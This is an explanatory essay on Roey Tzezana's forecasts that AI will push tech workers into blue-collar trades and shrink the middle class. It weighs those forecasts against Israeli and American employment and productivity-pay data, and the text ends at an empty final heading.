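# Roey Tzezana on AI, automation and the future of work

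## Who Roey Tzezana is and what the record contains

Roey Tzezana is an Israeli futures researcher at Tel Aviv University who writes and lectures about how new technology affects society, including work. Since at least 2016 he has argued publicly, mostly in Hebrew, that machines will push many people out of their current jobs. Lately he has added that many high-tech workers will end up in manual trades. He has also predicted the end of the comfortable middle class, and he worries that governments will act only after things have gone wrong.

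### Career and books

Tzezana earned a biology degree in 2005 and a doctorate in nanotechnology in 2011, both at the Technion in Israel, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, an advisory-board profile. Neither degree is in economics, which is relevant to any discussion of wages and national income. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Roey Tzezana* describes his field as "emerging and disruptive technologies", which he has studied with the European Union, the Israeli government and private companies. Older profiles place him at the university's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, and newer ones at its Blavatnik Center.

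He has also worked outside the university. Jio Institute's *Dr. Roey Tzezana* lists him as a former head of methodologies at SparkBeyond, an AI startup, and a former senior researcher at the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions and where he led research on human longevity. Two articles from 2026 describe his current posts. In July, the Globes journalist Hila Weissberg (2026), in *בחסות ה-AI הייטקיסטים יבינו שאין להם ברירה וילכו לצווארון הכחול* ("With AI, tech workers will see they have no choice and go blue-collar"), introduced him as a researcher of futures and AI at Tel Aviv University. In October, Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When AI learns to get round the rules"), described him as co-founder and chief research director of the SHIELD.ai Institute, which works on AI safety.

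His first book, *Guide to the Future*, came out in Hebrew in late 2013, with a subtitle about the technological revolutions that will change our lives. Readers crowdfunded it, and his Lifeboat Foundation profile lists it as a bestseller in three editions. *Tzezana, Roey*, an entry in the shared library catalogue VIAF, gives the English subtitle of his other book, *Rulers of the Future*, as "Leviathans, sharks and the hope for change". The Hebrew subtitle is built around *hon-shilton*, Israeli shorthand for the entanglement of big money and government. The entry dates the first book to 2013 but gives no year for the second. The subtitles suggest that Tzezana's interest in who owns the machines is not new.

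Most of what circulates about Roey Tzezana's career is short texts written to promote him as a lecturer. These profiles agree on his degrees and employers, but their praise deserves less trust. For example, according to the speaker's profile *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, an unnamed Israeli finance minister supposedly called one of his books "a book that every politician should read".

When he discussed robots and jobs in 2016, Tzezana called himself a pessimist about the short term and an optimist about the long term. Jewish Rhode Island's *The future is about to get better* advertised a lecture in which he would present data to show that humanity's situation improves decade after decade.

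### What a futures researcher does

The Israeli lecturer and reserve officer Gil-ad Arieli, in *חקר העתיד לתכנון ההווה* ("Studying the future to plan the present"), calls futures studies an oxymoron because nobody can observe the future. He still defends the field, because armies and companies have to plan and need analytical tools to do so, even though nobody can foretell what will happen. Practitioners in *Hawaii* (2016), a magazine article about the field's following in that state, are similarly modest and say they help clients shape the future and prepare for it more than they predict it. Many clients pay for this help, and one of the practitioners, Richard Kaipo Lum, has worked for the European Commission, the government of Singapore and PepsiCo. The strategist Roger Spitz, writing for the World Economic Forum, goes further and offers foresight as an alternative to prediction.

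The usual product is a scenario, a consistent story about one way things could go. To build a set of scenarios, a researcher picks a question and a year, lists the forces at work, and separates those that look settled from those that could go either way. Combining the two possible outcomes of one uncertain force with the two of another gives four scenarios.

Suppose a town wants to build a vocational school that will last until 2045, but doesn't know how quickly software will take over office work or how quickly robots will learn to work in cramped, messy buildings. If the software is fast and the robots are slow, former office workers fill the school. If both are fast, the electricians it trains lose their work too. If both are slow, the school looks much like one today, and if only the robots are fast, a vocational school is probably the wrong thing to build. The town needs a building that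 would be of some use in every case, so it doesn't have to know which one is coming. Researchers then add wild cards, which are events that seem unlikely but would change a great deal. In Live Forever Club's first-person profile *Roey Tzezana*, Tzezana names them among the things he most enjoys studying.

A forecast that someone can score works differently. It needs an event that will clearly either happen or not, a date, and a probability. A common yardstick is the Brier score,

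$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take a forecaster who puts 80% on Israel having fewer working programmers at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. If that comes true the score is 0.04, and if it does not the score is 0.64. A shrug of 50% earns 0.25 either way. Over many questions, the forecaster with the lowest average wins. Nobody can do this sum for a scenario, because its author never attached a probability to it. That makes scenarios useful for planning and nearly useless for finding out whether a futurist is any good.

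Tzezana works on both forecasts and scenarios. According to his Jio Institute profile, he builds autonomous forecasting systems and uses generative AI to simulate geopolitical scenarios. One of his columns, listed in Hayadan's *Future research*, is about a simulation that he and his colleagues ran with virtual copies of Iran's Ali Khamenei, Hezbollah's Hassan Nasrallah and their advisers. A single run of such a simulation is a scenario. Getting a forecast would require running it many times, counting the outcomes and checking the counts against events.

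His public statements about jobs fall somewhere in between, which makes them hard to judge. They are worded as forecasts. In 2016 he told Ilan Evyatar, a columnist at The Jerusalem Post, that low-skilled professions open to machines "will" need fewer and fewer workers. In the 2026 Globes headline, tech workers "will" go to blue-collar jobs. Neither statement comes with a year or a probability, so readers can use later evidence to check whether the world has moved in the direction he named, but they can't score his accuracy.

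### What he has said about work, and in what form

The main record consists of four public occasions and a handful of columns. These sources vary widely in how closely they follow Tzezana's own words.

- February 2016, the Knesset. The Science and Technology Committee of Israel's parliament held a debate on what robots would do to the labour market. Tzezana addressed it by video through a telepresence robot, a machine with a screen and camera that stands in for someone who is elsewhere. Members of parliament lined up to have their picture taken with the "Tzezanabot". Evyatar's column, complete but undated, is the source for the scene, and its reference to the Davos meeting "last month" on the Fourth Industrial Revolution points to February 2016. The column has direct quotations as well as paraphrase.
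- December 2019, an interview in the Israeli daily Haaretz. The evidence for it is a summary in English, Futurism's *This figure is the end of the world for the average people*. A blog post by Durden (2019), in *This Is The End Of The World For The Average Person*, bears the date 11 December 2019, so the interview appeared no later than that.
- January 2023 to May 2024, columns for Hayadan, an Israeli popular-science site. These are Tzezana's own writing, in English translation. The evidence consists of titles and summaries, plus the opening of one column.
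- 23 July 2026, a Globes podcast with Weissberg, the second episode in a series on whether people will have work. The evidence is the headline and the standfirst, the short summary printed beneath a headline.
- 1 December 2026, the Globes Israel Business Conference, where Tzezana discussed the labour market with the trend researcher Adi Yoffe. Here too the evidence is a headline and standfirst, by Nevo Shapir (2026), in *הייטקיסט יהיה אינסטלטור?* ("Will the tech worker be a plumber?").

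The 2016 column is the most reliable of these sources, but Tzezana said at least some of the quoted words directly to Evyatar, so the quotations are not a transcript of what the committee heard through the robot. The column's prediction that around 40 percent of today's jobs will disappear within 20 years is Evyatar's, though it could easily be mistaken for Tzezana's.

The Haaretz interview is weaker evidence because Tzezana's views passed from an interviewer to Futurism's summariser and then to bloggers. The phrase that made the headlines exists in two English versions, one about "the average people" and one about "the average person", so neither can count as his exact words. Durden's post exaggerates the claim in retelling it. Durden writes that Tzezana foresees a future without jobs, but the next sentence describes the badly paid jobs that will remain. Only the second sentence matches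 Futurism's summary, in which the remaining jobs pay less and more people live from one paycheck to the next.

The Globes items have a different problem, which is that headlines have to be short. Globes ran Weissberg's headline in two versions. In one, "many" tech workers will see that they have no choice and go to blue-collar work. The other omits "many" and so refers to tech workers in general. A few thousand programmers retraining as electricians would support the first version but not the second, so the milder one is the safer reading. A second Globes page for the same conversation, Weissberg (2026), *האם המקצוע שלכם ישרוד את המהפכה?* ("Will your profession survive the revolution?"), went up on 29 July with the audio. Its standfirst adds that the conversation covered who will suffer most, what the alternatives are, and the real possibility that people will come to prefer robots to other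 people.

The plumber in the headline about the December conference may be Tzezana's example or an editor's. According to the standfirst, which is clearer, Tzezana expects a move into blue-collar occupations, while Yoffe wants to break the full-time job into pieces. The July and December items, written by different journalists more than four months apart, report the same central forecast from Tzezana, so a misunderstanding is unlikely.

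That leaves the columns. Hayadan's *futurology*, an archive page, has 24 entries under Tzezana's name between January 2023 and May 2024. Most have nothing to do with employment. Readers could learn about petunias that glow in the dark, a boy who heard human voices for the first time after two drops in the ear, and robots that fight other robots in Ukraine. Four entries bear directly on work:

- 31 January 2023, on why autonomous taxis had reached the roads of some cities and were still far from replacing taxi drivers
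- 17 April 2023, on programmers who fear that ChatGPT will replace them
- 16 May 2023, with "lateral roots" as the answer to the threat that AI poses to the labour market
- 7 May 2024, on employers who use AI to interview applicants and monitor staff

In the taxi column, Tzezana starts from an expectation that had not come true and asks what went wrong, which is interesting for a futurist to write about. In Hayadan's *Even programmers are starting to fear that ChatGPT will replace them*, from April 2023, he writes that artists already feared for their livelihoods, whereas most computer people were excited, having learned to master the new tools. Anxiety was only beginning to show among computer people. Three years later, he told Weissberg that many of them would have to leave for other work.

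### Four terms from economics

The most common mistake in arguments about machines and jobs is to treat a machine's abilities as if they were job losses. Machines can be able to do a task for years before any jobs are lost to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), from the US National Academies, opens its chapter on the workforce by remarking that the industrialised world is "awash in jobs" despite fears of a jobless future.

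Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. The Taub Center, an Israeli institute for social and economic research, counts a task only if AI can do it as well as a person and faster. If a program could handle seven of a payroll clerk's ten regular tasks, the clerk's exposure is 70%. The clerk may still have a job for decades, because the other three tasks, such as calming an employee whose pay is wrong, may be the reason the firm wants a person there. Economists call it complementarity when a program does part of the work and makes the person more useful.

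Displacement is the loss of work because a machine now does it. If a supermarket installs self-service tills and lets four of its ten cashiers go, those four have been displaced. Displacement is hard to see in statistics. The Jerusalem Post reported a Taub Center finding that people from occupations at high risk from AI made up 14% to 16% of Israel's unemployed between 2019 and 2022, and a significantly larger share later. That comes closer to measuring displacement than an exposure score does, but it doesn't show why these people lost their jobs, since a clerk can also lose a job because the firm has lost its customers.

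Productivity is output per hour worked. If four bakers each work eight hours and make 640 loaves in total, their productivity is 20 loaves per hour worked. If a new oven lets them make 1,280 loaves in the same time, their productivity doubles. Whether all four keep their jobs depends on whether the town wants twice as much bread.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If the bakery has 4,000 shekels a day left after paying for flour and power, and spends 2,400 of that on wages, its labour share is 60%. The new oven raises the total to 6,000 and wages to 2,700, so the bakers earn more but their share falls to 45%. Economists calculate the labour share of a whole country in the same way. According to Futurism's paraphrase, Tzezana told Haaretz that almost none of the companies' new wealth would reach workers. This is a claim about the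 labour share, and it could come true even if all the workers kept their jobs.

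## Which jobs Tzezana expects machines to take

In 2016 Tzezana told Evyatar that any low-skilled profession that a machine could do would face "worsening labor conditions" and need fewer and fewer people. Ten years later he was talking about tech workers, some of the most sought-after workers in Israel. According to Weissberg's July 2026 headline, many of them will see that they have no choice and go to blue-collar work.

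These forecasts can both be right. The 2016 forecast covers jobs that are both low-skilled and open to automation, and plumbing, the one trade named in the Globes headlines, takes years to learn. Someone could consistently believe that machines will replace cashiers and programmers but not plumbers. Tzezana did change which workers he singles out. Evyatar added in 2016 that AI would gradually reach more than low-skilled jobs, but he did not attribute that claim to Tzezana.

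In columns from 2023, Tzezana wrote that machines had already made more progress with pictures and code than with driving. The 2026 forecast depends on the same pattern.

### From programming to plumbing

The Globes summaries give Tzezana's conclusion but not his argument. For the conclusion to hold, AI has to do so much of a tech worker's job that firms want fewer tech workers, robots have to take longer to reach the trades, and the people who lose their jobs have to prefer a trade to their other options.

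There is decent evidence that AI can do more and more office tasks. Debowy, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Trends and Artificial Intelligence in the Israeli Labor Market*, found that the average Israeli worker's exposure to AI rose by at least five percentage points between 2023 and 2024, mostly because the technology improved. It rose fastest in occupations where tasks can be completed without a person, which are common in finance, administration and commerce. Teachers and doctors are also exposed, but the researchers expect AI to help them more than replace them.

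It is harder to say whether firms then want fewer people. *How Artificial Intelligence Changed the Composition of the Unemployed in Israel* (Debowy, Epstein and Weiss, 2026) describes two earlier studies with different results. Hui and colleagues (2023) found that freelancers on an online platform lost work and income once AI tools could do their work. Hampole and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand fell for work exposed to AI, but workers moved to tasks that AI could not do, and total employment barely changed. The results may differ because firms can give employees other work when AI takes over a task, whereas clients hire freelancers for one task at a time.

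The second condition, that robots come later, has an economic basis. Once a program can write a database query, its owner can offer it to offices worldwide almost immediately, but someone has to build, buy and deliver each robot that can mend a pipe. Screen work is also already in text and numbers that a program can process, whereas a leaking pipe may be behind a tiled wall in a building whose plans are missing. Debowy told The Jerusalem Post that robots push people out of work more slowly than generative AI does because they are so expensive to introduce.

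The third condition is the weakest, because an unemployed programmer could go into work that isn't blue-collar, such as teaching or nursing, instead of a trade. Debowy also told The Jerusalem Post that Israel has a severe shortage of teachers, and someone who has written software for fifteen years can probably teach mathematics. Shavit Madhala-Brik, who studied the automation of Israeli jobs for the Taub Center, told The Times of Israel in *Will robots knock out Israel’s best jobs?* that medicine, nursing and the care of children and the elderly were all short of workers.

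Some programmers may not need to change careers. Raphael Kahan and Nina Fox (2026), in *יש אדם שאין לו תחליף בינה מלאכותית* ("There are people AI can't replace"), argued in November that not everyone should hurry to retrain for manual work. Their example was a weekend of huge failures at Microsoft and at American airports, which machines caused and people fixed. This is a good reason for a firm to keep some experts, but not a way to work out how many it needs.

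### The estimate from 2016

Evyatar's own prediction that around 40 percent of jobs would disappear probably comes from Madhala-Brik's work. In *Occupations at Risk* (2015), she estimated that within two decades, computers or machines were likely to replace the workers who supply about 40 percent of Israel's work hours.

She borrowed her method from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, whose 2013 paper rated American occupations by the risk of computerisation. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 1, and the high-risk share is the percentage of working hours spent in high-scoring occupations. In the Taub Center's *The digital world* (2016), that share is 39% for people aged 25 to 64, with 20% of hours at medium risk and 41% at low risk. The high-risk group was about a million workers. The underlying employment figures dated from 2011, according to Elis and Gravé-Lazi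 in *A million Israelis could lose jobs to computerization, shows report*.

Evyatar made small errors in repeating these numbers. He gave 39% as a share of the labour force, but it is a share of hours. He also gave 57% as the figure for the Arab sector, but it applies only to non-Jewish men. For women, Jewish or not, the figure was 39%.

The list of occupations has aged badly. Madhala-Brik's high-risk group included construction workers as well as tailors, bookkeepers and clerks, and The Times of Israel listed computer programmers among those who were safe for now. Someone following this advice in 2016 would have left construction for programming, but Tzezana now predicts that workers will move in the opposite direction. Madhala-Brik did better when she considered more than education. She rated accountants and bank tellers as high-risk although many had degrees, and hairdressers as low-risk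 although few did.

A later Taub Center study of the pre-coronavirus labour market put only about 15% of jobs at high risk. Much of the gap between that figure and the institute's earlier 39% probably comes from method. Madhala-Brik gave each occupation a single score, so a bookkeeper who types in invoices counted the same as one who mostly handles disputes with the tax authority. The later study looked at how often workers use particular skills. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither deserves much weight as a forecast of lost jobs. Madhala-Brik warned that a high-risk share of 41%, the figure The Times of Israel used, did not mean that 41% of people would be unemployed.

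### What has happened to programmers

By 2026 the Taub Center could study whether AI had already affected unemployment. Debowy, Epstein and Weiss used about a million monthly observations from Israel's Labour Force Surveys, from January 2019 to September 2025, to calculate quarterly unemployment rates in 46 occupations. They gave each occupation a fixed AI exposure score from 2024, then tested whether higher scores were more strongly associated with higher unemployment after AI tools spread than before. They controlled for job vacancies, each occupation's unemployment in 2019 and economy-wide shocks.

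In 2022, occupations more exposed to AI had lower unemployment than the rest, as one would expect if developers aimed AI at expensive workers in short supply. From the second quarter of 2024 this reversed, and the more exposed occupations had slightly higher unemployment. By the latest quarter, ten extra points of exposure went with unemployment about 0.1 percentage points above average, compared with 0.2 points below average three years earlier.

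The researchers then looked closely at two occupations and found that AI accounted for 12% to 20% of the rise in unemployment among programmers between 2022 and 2024–2025, and for 10% to 26% of the rise among telephone sales representatives. Ynetnews' *AI drives rise in unemployment among programmers and sales workers* gave single figures of about 15% and 18%, and Epstein told The Jerusalem Post that AI explained about a fifth of the rise for programmers.

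It would be easy to read 15% as the share of programmers who lost their jobs to AI. The real number is far smaller. Unemployment among programmers rose by 1.5 percentage points, so

$$1.5 \times 0.12 = 0.18 \quad \text{and} \quad 1.5 \times 0.20 = 0.30$$

Out of every 1,000 programmers, 15 more were unemployed than in 2022, and AI accounts for two or three of those 15. Debowy and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for at most about 1,000 unemployed workers across both occupations, which employ roughly a quarter of a million people.

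In a government survey from June 2025, about 5.5% of high-tech and finance workers were employed by firms that had reduced their workforce because of AI. Ynetnews reported this as a 5.5% cut in staff, but the figure counts everyone who works at those firms. A firm with 1,000 employees that lets one person go adds all 1,000 to it.

The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It compares occupations with one another, so it can't measure AI's effect on total unemployment, which had not risen. Israel's high-tech slowdown began at about the same time as the spread of AI, although leaving out high-tech occupations hardly changed the result. The data stop in September 2025, before the much more capable systems of 2026, so a small effect then is weak evidence against a forecast about the coming years.

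The study also can't properly test Tzezana's prediction, because it counts unemployed people by the occupation in which they are looking for work or last worked. A programmer who has become an electrician no longer appears in the figures for unemployed programmers. If thousands of people made the move Tzezana predicts, programmer unemployment could even fall. A proper test would follow people from their last job to their next one and count how many went from tech to a trade.

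The focus on tech workers, as in the forecast that programmers will become plumbers, may also draw attention away from people at greater risk. In the 2025 Taub study, more than a quarter of women worked in the occupations that AI is most likely to replace, compared with less than a fifth of men, partly because many women work as secretaries, in sales and in telephone customer service.

### Beginners or veterans?

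Tzezana's forecast, as Globes worded it, is about people who already work in tech. But if AI mainly makes it harder for beginners to get hired, fewer young people will enter high-tech, and hardly anyone will have to leave it for plumbing.

The best-known evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), which used records covering about 25 million workers from the largest payroll company in the United States. As Debowy and colleagues summarise it, employment fell by 13% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations at risk of replacement, with no meaningful effect on older workers. Epstein says the same is happening in Israel, where veterans become more efficient with AI and "juniors are the first to pay the price". In his own study, at least half of AI's effect on programmers came from a worse match between job seekers and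 available jobs. This is consistent with his claim, but the study did not measure unemployment by age.

Other American data look less dramatic. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is compatible with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a loss confined to people under 26 would barely move the average for all ages. A finding in a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, is harder to reconcile with theirs. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year, so something else must have started the fall.

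Figures from the Israeli Employment Service show the opposite pattern. According to Walla's *פסיכולוגיה פשוטה* (2026) ("Simple psychology"), the number of high-tech jobseekers with more than eight years' experience had grown by about 181% since 2023, against about 43% for those at the start of their careers. These percentages depend on how large each group was to begin with. A rise from 100 to 281 is 181%, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,430 is only 43% but adds more than twice as many people. The Israeli figures support Tzezana's forecast better than the American ones do, because experienced people are the ones who would have to change occupation. But they don't show that AI caused the increase, or that any of these jobseekers took up a trade.

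### How long manual work stays safe

Blue-collar jobs differ in how exposed they are to automation. The Jerusalem Post lists plumbers, house painters, barbers and firefighters among the workers AI will probably not replace, but the same article lists warehouse and factory workers among those at risk. Debowy told the newspaper that robots had replaced a third of workers in Israel's traditional manufacturing in recent years. A programmer who took the forecast to mean that any manual job is safe could move into one that is soon automated.

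Robots are also improving. Google DeepMind makes versions of its Gemini AI models that control robots, and Mercedes-Benz has tried out humanoid robots in its factories. A production line is an easy place for a robot compared with a stranger's bathroom, since the parts are familiar and the floor is flat. Longer jobs are also less forgiving. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot managed each of them 95% of the time, without being able to notice and correct its mistakes, it would finish the whole repair only

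$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36% of the time. A robot that can correct its own mistakes would do much better, and that ability may matter more for plumbers than a few extra points of success on any single step.

None of this establishes when robots will take over manual work. Debowy attributes their slow arrival to cost, which can fall. A programmer who retrains at 35 needs the new occupation to last another thirty years. It is hard to be confident that any manual job will last that long, given that the Taub Center's list of safe occupations went out of date in ten years.

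Tzezana's conversation with Weissberg also raised the real possibility that people will come to prefer robots to other people. Neither Globes summary connects this to a particular job, but it would weaken a common reason for thinking some work is safe. Madhala-Brik put occupations that need social intelligence at low risk, and The Jerusalem Post's list of safe jobs includes midwives and others who deal with people directly. Such a job can survive even after a machine learns to do it if customers want a human being, but it loses that protection if they prefer the machine because it is always patient or less embarrassing to deal with. That preference seems more likely for some services than for others. Far more people might choose a robot to clean the bathroom than to deliver a baby.

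### Yoffe's alternative

Tzezana expects people to change occupations, but Adi Yoffe, the trend researcher who appeared with him in December, would change the full-time job itself. Shapir quotes her as wanting to "take the 100% job and cut it into pieces". The two ideas are compatible, since a programmer could write software two days a week and install solar panels for three.

Suppose AI halves the bookkeeping at two small firms, each with one full-time bookkeeper, so that each firm needs someone for only half the week. One bookkeeper could work full-time across both firms, but the other would then have no work. Or both could stay on half-time and look for other work to fill the week. Splitting jobs into parts makes the remaining work easier to share, but a bookkeeper left with half a week still needs someone to offer work for the other half.

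## Why Tzezana expects the middle class to shrink

In 2019 Tzezana worried more about how much jobs would pay than about whether people would have them. *Futurist Predicts "The End of the World as We Know It"*, Dan Robitzki's Futurism summary of the Haaretz interview, outlines the reasoning. Machines raise output per hour, but wages lag behind. The jobs that survive automation tend to pay less, so companies get richer and almost none of the new wealth reaches workers. A country can then have low unemployment while most of its people barely get by and a few are extremely rich.

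Tzezana's best-known line, which calls a figure "the end of the world", referred to the growing gap between productivity and wages. Neither Robitzki nor Durden gives the number, or the country and years it covered. The figure may have been a chart rather than a single number, since economists often draw this gap as two lines that start together and move apart.

Durden's post quotes the interview at greater length. In those quotations, Tzezana's example of people falling out of the middle class is factory workers who lost their jobs to trade rather than automation, when the work moved to China. Machines come in later, when the factories return to the United States and no longer need the workers.

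### A smaller share of a larger total

As an illustration, suppose an hour of work produces 100 shekels' worth of goods and the worker gets 60 of them, a labour share of 60%. Output per hour then rises by 50%, to 150 shekels, while hourly pay rises by only 10%, to 66. With prices unchanged, the new labour share is

$$\frac{60 \times 1.10}{100 \times 1.50} = \frac{66}{150} = 0.44$$

or 44%. The owners' part goes from 40 shekels to 84, so it more than doubles.

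Like the bakers with the new oven, this worker earns more despite getting a smaller share, and can buy 10% more than before. Two recent theoretical papers emphasize this possibility. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a range in which AI replaces people easily enough to lower their share of income, but not so easily that their pay falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as the labour share declined. According to the second paper, however, wages could fall in some sectors, and inequality would grow because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

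Tzezana also told Haaretz that 60% of most companies' sales are to the general public, so the whole economy would enter a crisis if the public couldn't afford a new computer. In the example above, however, workers can afford more computers than before. The crisis he describes would happen only if pay fell or owners left much of their extra 44 shekels unspent.

### How far pay has fallen behind

The gap Tzezana described exists in many rich countries, though its size depends on how economists measure it. *GAGI* (2026), a paper proposing a measure of national welfare that accounts for inequality, cites International Labour Organization figures showing that productivity in high-income countries rose by 29% between 1999 and 2024, while real wages rose by 15%. Japan comes closer to Tzezana's description, since its productivity rose by 18% between 2000 and 2024 while real pay per worker fell by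 4%.

Much of the dispute is over prices. American productivity rose by 44.7% between 2000 and 2024, and real hourly pay, including benefits, by 24.5%. If statisticians had used the same prices for both, the labour share would have fallen from 63.3% to about

$$63.3 \times \frac{124.5}{144.7} \approx 54.5$$

percent. By 2022 it had actually fallen to 59.1%, less than half as far. The two years' difference may explain a little of this, but most of it probably comes from prices. Statisticians adjust pay for the prices of what households buy, and output for the prices of what businesses produce. If rents rise faster than the price of software, a programmer's pay buys less even when the employer hands over the same share of revenue. That still hurts the programmer, but the employer hasn't taken the money.

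Benefits matter too, because a firm that puts more into pensions and less into wages can seem to be holding pay down when it isn't. The choice between the average and the median, which is the pay of the person in the middle, also matters. Large executive bonuses can raise the average, so the median is usually better for questions about the middle class, but it can also mislead. Meital Weisberg's (2026) Globes article *סקר מגלה* ("Survey reveals") reports on a survey of 2,900 Israeli high-tech workers whose median pay was 40,000 shekels a month. The real rise was only 3%, and there were far fewer juniors. If five people earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand shekels, the median is 30 thousand. If the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median rises to 35 thousand, although nobody has had a raise.

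In *Productivity and Pay* (2017), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers asked instead whether pay grows faster when productivity does. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 extra percentage points of growth in median and average pay. This is good evidence against the view that workers no longer gain from progress. But pay still fell behind productivity, so something else must have held it down while productivity was pushing it up.

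Yoni Ben-Bassat gives the most useful figures for Israel in *New Arlozorov Forum report on the decoupling of wages from productivity*. Pay and productivity in Israeli business grew at roughly the same rate from 1981 to 2001, but pay began to fall behind in 2004. The average wage in 2021 was 11,773 shekels a month. Had it kept up with productivity, it would have been 11.5% higher, or about 16% higher after allowing for the faster rise in the prices workers pay.

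The labour share in Israel averaged 74% from 1995 to 2003 and had fallen to 64% by 2021. But in 2018, the year before Tzezana's interview, it had recovered to 71%, so Israeli data at the time gave little support for the word "catastrophe". The share lost seven of those ten points between 2018 and 2021, which makes his forecast look better, although the 2021 figure may exaggerate the lasting change because it dates from the pandemic.

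It is less clear that machines caused the fall. Ben-Bassat mainly blames workers' weaker bargaining power and wants more of them in unions. The Histadrut, Israel's trade-union federation, published the work and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the economist Yosef Zeira (2013), in *המחאה החברתית וכלכלת ישראל* ("The social protest and Israel's economy"), had already blamed government policy for much the same problems, including the spread of contract work and a minimum wage that the state didn't enforce.

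The timing also leaves the cause uncertain. Ben-Bassat finds that the gap between pay and productivity in Israel grew mostly in the recoveries after three crises, and that the two otherwise moved together. This seems odd if steadily improving machines were responsible, but automation could also widen the gap in bursts, because firms reorganise jobs around new technology more during recessions, according to IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?*

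The labour share has moved much more slowly than in the illustration. The American share fell by 4.2 points in 22 years, and at that pace a fall of 16 points would take more than 80 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom *GAGI* cites, projects a further fall of about one point over the next decade. The fall would be far larger than that if AI takes over office work as quickly as Tzezana now expects.

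### Fewer jobs in the middle

The labour share doesn't measure how pay is divided among workers. The relevant evidence for that is job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while those in the middle shrink. Economists explain this by saying that computers took over routine tasks first. Siu and Jaimovich (2019), in *Automation and the middle class*, describe routine jobs as those whose tasks follow a well-defined procedure. Bookkeeping and assembly work are examples, and they used to pay a middling wage. Cleaning pays less but requires people to move around untidy rooms, which machines did badly. Engineers also kept their jobs, and became more productive because computers did their tedious calculations.

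Routine jobs made up about half of American employment until the mid-1980s and about a third by the time the UBS Center published *disappearing middle class*. In *Robots are polarizing society one paycheck at a time*, the Tel Aviv University economist Ofer Setty says the share fell from almost 60% in the early 1980s to 40% in 2017. The estimates differ, presumably because researchers disagree about which jobs count as routine, but both show a large decline.

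This supports Tzezana's claim that automation removes middle-class jobs. It is weaker support for his prediction of a society in which a few people are rich and most barely get by. In a group of 100 workers, 30 might have low-paid jobs, 40 middle-income jobs and 30 well-paid jobs. If ten leave the middle and half of them move up, the middle shrinks to 30, but the number in well-paid jobs rises to 35. Tzezana's prediction requires nearly everyone who leaves the middle to move down, or well-paid jobs to start disappearing too.

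Those well-paid jobs now look less secure. In 2022 Setty put programmers in the group that benefits most from automation, but in 2026 Tzezana expected many of them to leave for blue-collar work. If AI is best at the work that computers used to make more valuable, past polarization is a poor guide to the future.

Tzezana thinks democracy is at risk because it depends on the middle class. He argues that lower-class workers find it harder to vote intelligently. This argument is weak, because a bookkeeper who becomes a courier doesn't forget what she knows about politics. A more defensible claim is that people who have lost their place in society stop trusting those who run it.

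### New jobs and what they pay

The usual objection to forecasts like Tzezana's is that new jobs have always replaced old ones. Ziv Katzir raised this objection in 2024, when he headed Israel's national AI program. He told Hodaya Karish-Hazony (2024), in *The man in charge of AI in Israel predicts professions will disappear*, that some professions would vanish and others would appear, but "there will be no mass unemployment". One of his examples was the pathologist, who looks for cancer cells under a microscope. He expects laboratories using AI to analyse ten or even a hundred times as many biopsies and to send only the difficult ones to a person.

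Whether that keeps pathologists in work depends on how much the number of biopsies grows. Suppose AI can handle nine out of ten biopsies without a pathologist. If a laboratory goes from 100 biopsies a week to 1,000, its pathologists still have 100 to examine, but if it goes only to 300, they have 30. Katzir's optimism is reasonable for medicine, where there is a shortage of pathologists and a lot of unmet need, but few companies need to issue ten times as many payroll slips.

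The researcher Hillel Gershoni made a broader version of the argument to Israel National News. He said that typists and ice sellers lost their work, but other jobs appeared and society became wealthier. Historical evidence largely supports him. Setty notes that farming fell from 40% of the American workforce to 2% over the twentieth century, while services grew in ways that were hard to predict. According to IZA World of Labor, most of the growth in American employment since 1940 has been in job titles that did not exist then.

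Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and new tasks*, explain why this happens. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers demand for their work. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that machines can't do. Without new tasks, workers would have fewer and fewer old ones, and labour's share of income would steadily fall. New technologies have prevented this by creating new tasks for people. The optimistic case therefore depends on both higher productivity and new work that people do better than machines, and AI may learn that work soon after it appears.

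In remarks quoted by Durden, Tzezana answers the objection by saying that the interesting question is "not whether new jobs will be created" but how fast old jobs disappear, new ones open and the required skills change. He finds that speed "overwhelming". He also claims that the surviving jobs pay less. Given both claims, Katzir and Gershoni could be right about unemployment without refuting him, because a typist who becomes a lower-paid cleaner counts as employed, just as one who becomes a programmer does.

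Katzir and Gershoni both concede part of Tzezana's point. Katzir said a "desert generation" would need help adjusting, a reference to the Israelites who left Egypt but never reached the promised land. Gershoni accepted that older workers trained on outdated technology may suffer, and that disruption often hurts the young more. They disagree with Tzezana about how many people will lose out and for how long.

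*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models one possible course, in which workers whom AI can replace lose pay while firms adopt it, and their wages start rising again once the transition is complete. Workers whom AI complements gain throughout. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* (2019), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky thinks history supports the optimists, but he quotes a warning that past transitions took "decades, not years". If wages take 25 years to recover, a clerk who is 45 when they fall will have retired by then.

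### When programmers become plumbers

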